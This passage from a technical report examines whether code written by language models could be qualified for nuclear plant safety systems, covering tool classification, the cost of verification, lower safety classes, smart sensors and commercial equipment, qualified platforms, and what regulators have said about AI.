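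TCL1 differs from the similarly named class T1 in IEC 61508. A T1 tool cannot affect the running code, but a TCL1 tool may cause harm if nobody catches its errors. Under IEC 61508, the Nvidia reviewer would probably be a T2 tool, since it can miss a fault but not create one. Under the nuclear common position, a project would have to answer much the same two questions about the reviewer.

The low classification depends on people continuing to review the requirements properly. If they relax because the AI has found nothing, confidence that defects will be caught later is no longer justified. Di Miscio and Saracino try to limit this risk by tuning the tool to raise false alarms rather than miss defects. They would introduce AI that writes requirements or other documents only after the AI reviewers have proved dependable, and only inside deterministic controls. A nuclear project could sensibly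 follow the same order, using a model to review the trip's requirements before using one to write its code.

### Whether the saving survives the checking

Using a model to write a single function would probably not save time overall. As an invented example, suppose that writing the trip code for one function by hand takes 40 hours and a model saves 35 of them. Keeping the records and testing the adopting engineer's understanding might take 25 hours per function, which leaves a saving of 10. Securing the environment and agreeing on the approach with the regulator might take another 180 hours, but the project does that only once, so it would break even after 18 functions. If the records and testing took 35 hours per function instead of 25, the project would never break even.

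Many nuclear projects also have little code to write by hand. On TELEPERM XS, for instance, a qualified generator already writes the C code. A language model would help mainly where the platform has no suitable function block, and its output would need more review than the generator's.

A project would probably save more by using a model to check code than to write it, because a model can now cheaply do the kind of mathematical work that cost so much at Darlington, at least on simple programs. The model could write proofs, suggest extra tests and look for missing requirements even if people or a qualified generator wrote all the code. Because a proof checker would reject any wrong proof, the project would need far fewer of the records and agreements that generated code requires.

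## Lower safety classes and bought-in equipment

The demands on generated code depend on the safety class of the system that runs it. A reactor trip belongs to the highest class, so a project that would struggle to qualify a model's code for the flux-rate trip might still get it accepted for a display in a lower class. Some of a plant's software also arrives inside equipment that the licensee bought ready-made, so the plant might already contain generated code without anyone there knowing.

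### What regulators may relax

Chapter 1.11 of the common position lists clauses that regulators may relax, or not enforce at all, for safety related systems. They include three clauses on tools that are especially hard for a language model to meet:

- 1.5.3.4, which gives the regulator access to the toolmaker's quality assurance documents;
- 1.5.3.7, which allows only validated tools and requires verification and validation of what a transformation tool produces;
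- 1.5.3.8, which requires further review of a transformation tool's output unless the project has a special justification.

If a regulator relaxed the first clause, AI companies' secrecy about their training records would matter less. If it relaxed the third, a project could in principle use a model's code without reviewing it.

A project would probably find it hard to get that far. The licensee has to justify each relaxation, define it in the safety demonstration plan at the start, and work out what happens if the system fails. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also says that relaxations reduce the evidence a licensee needs but do not permit worse software. They should affect only matters with an indirect influence on the program's behaviour, such as tool validation, documentation, traceability and the independence of the verification team. Reviewing a model's code seems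 to have a more direct influence, because reviewers find and correct the model's mistakes.

It is less clear whether the other tool clauses apply to safety related systems, because the task force has not considered this for most of its common positions. A regulator might ask for an analysis of the faults a model could introduce (1.5.3.6), or of the changes in a new version (1.5.3.5), so the project should settle this in the plan.

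Even in the highest safety class, the task force accepts that certain requirements of IEC 60880 can be relaxed if a safety system needs a probability of failure on demand of only 10⁻¹ to 10⁻². Its example is a set of airborne radiation detectors that seal the containment if the protection system has failed to detect a loss of coolant. A function like this would be an easier first use of generated code in a safety system than the reactor trip.

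### What IEC 62138 requires

IEC 62138, the software standard for categories B and C, covers quality assurance, verification, configuration management, the choice of tools and languages, and defences against common-cause failure, in addition to testing (IEC, 2018). The 2018 edition added requirements on traceability, so a project that used a model to generate code for a category B function would still need links between requirements and code.

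The standard also has rules for "pre-developed" software, meaning software that exists before the project. The 2018 edition made the criteria for evidence that such software is correct more precise. A project could not use these rules for a plant's display program written by a model, because the standard does not count plant-specific application software as pre-developed.

### The same code in a display and in the trip channel

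Suppose a model writes the code that calculates the flux rate and applies the two limits, *H* and *L*. One plant uses the code in the trip channel. Another uses it in a control-room display that shows the rate and turns red when the rate is high, while hand-written code in a separate system trips the reactor. The next table compares the demands on the code in each use, based on the task force's example of graded requirements for new software and the tool clauses.

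| Demand | Trip channel | Display, if safety related |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker's quality records | Available to the regulator | May be relaxed |
| Validated tools | Required | In the example, but may be relaxed |
| Evidence of staff experience | Required | Required |
| Analysis of common-cause failure | Required | Required |
| Verification after each phase | By an independent team | Required, but not necessarily by an independent team |
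| Validation | Independent | Independent |
| Independent assessment | Required | Not in the example |

The display therefore avoids some of the most expensive checks, but it still needs competent staff and independent validation. According to the example, a display that was not important to safety would need little more than clear specifications, standard tools, professional quality assurance, the supplier's own checks and commissioning on site.

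The failure analysis shows why the lower demands can be reasonable. Suppose the code contains the earlier fault that silently holds the last rate when a reading goes off scale. This can prevent a shutdown if the fault is in the trip channels. If it is in the display, the screen keeps showing a normal-looking 2 percent per second while the separate system shuts the reactor down. Operators would see a wrong number, but the trip alarm and other instruments would contradict it.

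That conclusion depends on how the plant uses the display, and two changes would undermine it:

1. *The operators rely on it to shut the reactor down.* If the safety analysis assumes that they will press the manual shutdown button when this display turns red, its correct behaviour may be essential to a safety function. The system would then no longer be merely safety related.
2. *It sends data to the trip system.* If engineers can use the display to change *H* in the trip processor, its software must normally have the same class as the trip. The exceptions are where somebody checks the data independently by a different method, or where the licensee shows that the display's software cannot corrupt the data or the trip software.

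After ten years without trouble, the plant's operator might want to move the display's code into the trip channel, but those ten years would be weak evidence that the code is safe there. The task force warns that a new use may run parts of a program that the old use never did. A display used only in normal operation may never have received an off-scale reading, so a fault in the code that handles such readings could first appear during an accident.

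### Commercial products that contain generated code

A licensee may acquire generated code without choosing to. Adelard warned the British regulator in March 2026 that commercial off-the-shelf products will probably contain more and more code written by language models. Adelard gives no count of such products, but the forecast is easy to believe. Makers of sensors, power supplies and controllers sell mostly to other industries, and they have the same reasons as any other software company to use a coding assistant.

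Chapter 1.4 of the common position covers software that existed before the project (pre-existing software). For a safety system, clause 1.4.3.7 requires the same assessment of the final product as for new software, but explicitly does not extend this requirement to the production process. If the specification is missing, the project may have to reconstruct it from the code.

This seems to help generated code, since an assessor would examine the finished program whoever wrote it, but two other clauses also cover how the program was developed. Clause 1.4.3.6 requires the developers to have followed good software engineering practice and suitable quality standards. Clause 1.4.3.9 requires that the information needed to evaluate the development process be available. A maker could probably meet both if it used a model carefully, with reviews and tests, but it would have difficulty with the second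 if it kept no record of how it used the model.

For pre-existing software, a licensee can also use operating history as evidence, which new software lacks. Experience with an earlier version counts only if an analysis shows that later releases left the relevant parts unaffected. Suppose a sensor has worked in hundreds of plants for 15 years, and its maker then uses an AI model to rewrite the firmware in a more modern style. Even if the sensor behaves exactly as before, the licensee can't use those 15 years as evidence unless it shows that the rewrite left the relevant parts unaffected.

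### Smart sensors

The task force reports that conventional sensors are becoming unavailable, so plants increasingly have to buy smart ones, whose built-in programs can be large for what they do. The nuclear industry analysed one sensor that had 16,000 lines of code for measuring and 100,000 more for communicating over a digital network.

A smart sensor normally takes the class of the system that contains it (clause 1.2.3.4). Under chapter 1.15, the licensee compares the maker's production process with a suitable safety standard and fills any gaps with compensating evidence. It also runs its own confidence-building programme, which might include static analysis and statistical tests. The evidence on the production process includes the "pedigree and experience of designers", which is as hard to apply to an AI model as the rules on staff competence.

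How much of the program the licensee needs to see depends on the reliability it requires.

| Required pfd | Access to source code |
|---|---|
| Worse than 10⁻² | May not be necessary |
| 10⁻² | Expected, but there are alternatives if the maker refuses |
| 10⁻³ | Required, with rigorous analysis |

Statistical testing is the preferred alternative at 10⁻², once the licensee has shown that it tried to get the code and that no simpler or already justified device is available. Using the same calculation as for the trip, 99 percent confidence requires 459 random tests without a failure, which is practical. Statistical testing works equally well for human-written and generated code, but the tests must include the steep changes that occur in accidents.

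The other option is to use different instruments, each with a claim weaker than 10⁻². The licensee then has to argue that the instruments are diverse, and audit their makers to support the argument. The audit would be a good time to ask whether the makers used the same AI model to generate code, because that could give the instruments a shared fault.

These rules suggest that generated code may well enter nuclear plants through modest instruments before anyone proposes it for a reactor trip system. At a pfd worse than 10⁻², a licensee may never look at the source code. The licensee would then miss poor code whether a person or a model wrote it, so AI did not create this loophole. But because of it, a project that openly uses a model to write display software could face more questions than a sensor maker who never mentions using one.

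### Qualified platforms

A platform, such as TELEPERM XS, is a set of hardware, software and engineering tools from which a supplier builds systems for particular plants. In March 2026 the IEC published IEC 63413, a standard for qualifying platforms (IEC, 2026). The first of its two steps qualifies the platform for anticipated uses, independently of any plant, and the second deals with the system built on it for a particular plant.

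The standard covers new and existing platforms, their engineering tools and the life cycle process behind them. It gathers the relevant requirements from IEC 60880, IEC 62138 and other standards, and adds no new functional requirements for classified systems. It also allows assessors to judge new design techniques by adapting its principles, which leaves room for a case based on generated code.

A language model could be used at either step. If a platform's maker uses one to write a new function block for hysteresis, the extra records and checks belong to the first step. Many plants can benefit from them, so generated code would be more economical than in a single project. If a plant's engineers instead have a model draw the diagram that connects the blocks, the platform's qualification does not show whether the diagram is correct, so they need separate evidence.

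The platform route is also the most likely to reveal how the code was produced. Clause 1.18.3.11 of the common position requires information about the development environment, procedures and software tools, along with development records and evidence of competence. A maker that complied fully would have to name any AI model it had used. The clause also requires a system for reporting errors to every platform user, which is important because a faulty block could be in use at many plants.

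### Whether a buyer could find out

For a smart sensor in a safety system, clause 1.15.3.15 calls for the licensee to have full access to information on how the maker produced the software, but makers often resist. The task force lists reasons including trade secrets, the work involved, and the possibility that the documents will reveal defects. Nuclear customers also buy too few sensors to have much influence.

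It is not possible to tell reliably from source code whether AI wrote it, and an engineer may have edited the model's draft. Even the equipment's maker may not know, if its staff used chatbots without keeping a record or if another company supplied the 100,000 lines of communications code.

Updates make this harder. The licensee must confirm that the installed device has the same version as the one it assessed, but a version number shows only that something changed. The common position does require purchasing arrangements that detect when a maker replaces a conventional sensor with a smart one. Neither chapter 1.4 nor chapter 1.15 has an equivalent rule for a change from hand-written to generated code. A licensee could add one to its contracts by asking the maker to:

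- identify the parts of the program that a model wrote or substantially changed, including parts from subcontractors;
- state which model it used and how people reviewed and tested the output;
- give notice before any release in which these answers change;
- allow an auditor to check the answers against the development records.

A small buyer might not get these terms. Several licensees could ask together, or commission a certificate from an outside assessor, since a maker may agree to open its records once for many customers. The task force advises buyers to agree in advance on how much detail they will receive. A licensee could not settle the question with a certificate of compliance with IEC 61508 that does not describe the development process, and it must also be competent to judge the evidence behind the certificate.

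If the maker refuses to say or does not know, it is safest to assume that recent firmware may contain generated code. The licensee should avoid any argument that depends on human authorship, such as a claim that two companies' programs are diverse because different engineers wrote them. It can still argue from analysis and testing of the finished product.

### What regulators have said about AI

Most of the regulators' work on AI concerns models that operate in a plant or advise its staff. Some of it also helps with code that a model wrote.

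*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), comes closest to a joint policy. It sorts uses of AI into four groups by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. One group covers systems whose failure could significantly affect safety, but whose output people can verify before acting on it. The regulators give tools that help design safety systems as a possible example, and say that this group needs a robust verification process for any output. A model that drafts trip code fits this group well.

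The paper also points to the existing software tool requirements in IEEE 7-4.3.2 and IEC 60880 as rules that may apply, or at least as a starting point. To classify an AI system, it considers whether the tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether people can verify the output by other means. The common position raises much the same questions about a code generator. The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and it warns that acceptance by one regulator does not bind the others.

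In the United States, the Southwest Research Institute studied whether the NRC's rules could accommodate AI. According to the NRC, the institute reviewed the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found the framework generally sufficient. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 71 guides had potential gaps, in eight categories. One category was software for safety-related applications. The institute judged the guides in this category adequate for both AI and other software, but thought complementary guidance might be needed.

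That finding is mainly about software that contains AI. It matters less for generated code, which is ordinary software once frozen and already covered by the guides. A more useful finding for an applicant may be that most of the NRC's requirements specify what must be done without requiring that a person do it. An applicant could cite this to support letting a model draft code, but would still have to verify the code and employ competent staff.

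The NRC has not yet decided what further guidance it needs. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) presented nine options from a staff working group. The group preferred new documents, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. Its four least favoured options included new regulations and no change. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers have difficulty telling whether an application is complete, and recommended early meetings and shared drafts. That is sensible advice for a project with generated code, which has even less guidance to follow. Under an executive order, the NRC now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI", so a search for newer NRC documents needs to include both terms.

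British work has concentrated on AI in operation. In 2023 ONR and an industry research forum, CINIF, supported a regulatory sandbox, an exercise for exploring a new technology with the regulator, and Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases for it. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) then proposed a programme of research for ONR. It grades systems that contain AI by their autonomy, the consequences of their failure and how easily others would detect a failure. A frozen trip program has no autonomy in this sense, so the grading does not help decide whether a model may write one.

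According to the route map, the nuclear industry is still early in its first phase. The route map recommends surveying licensees, manufacturers and AI suppliers about how they plan to use AI. ONR could use such a survey to ask equipment makers whether they use AI models to write their firmware, which would test Adelard's own forecast about commercial products.

### No precedent to cite

None of the NRC's November 2026 page on its AI work, Dennis's slides, or the account in Nuclear Engineering International mentions an application involving generated code in a nuclear plant, or an approval or refusal of one. An applicant therefore has no precedent to cite from these sources.

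This is weak evidence that no case exists. None of the three was meant to list software submissions, and a supplier may have discussed the matter privately with a regulator. Generated code could also be running inside a commercial device that a licensee assessed without asking who wrote its program. The first team to declare generated code for a safety system would probably have to work out with its regulator what evidence is acceptable as the project proceeds, and the natural place to start is the safety demonstration plan.
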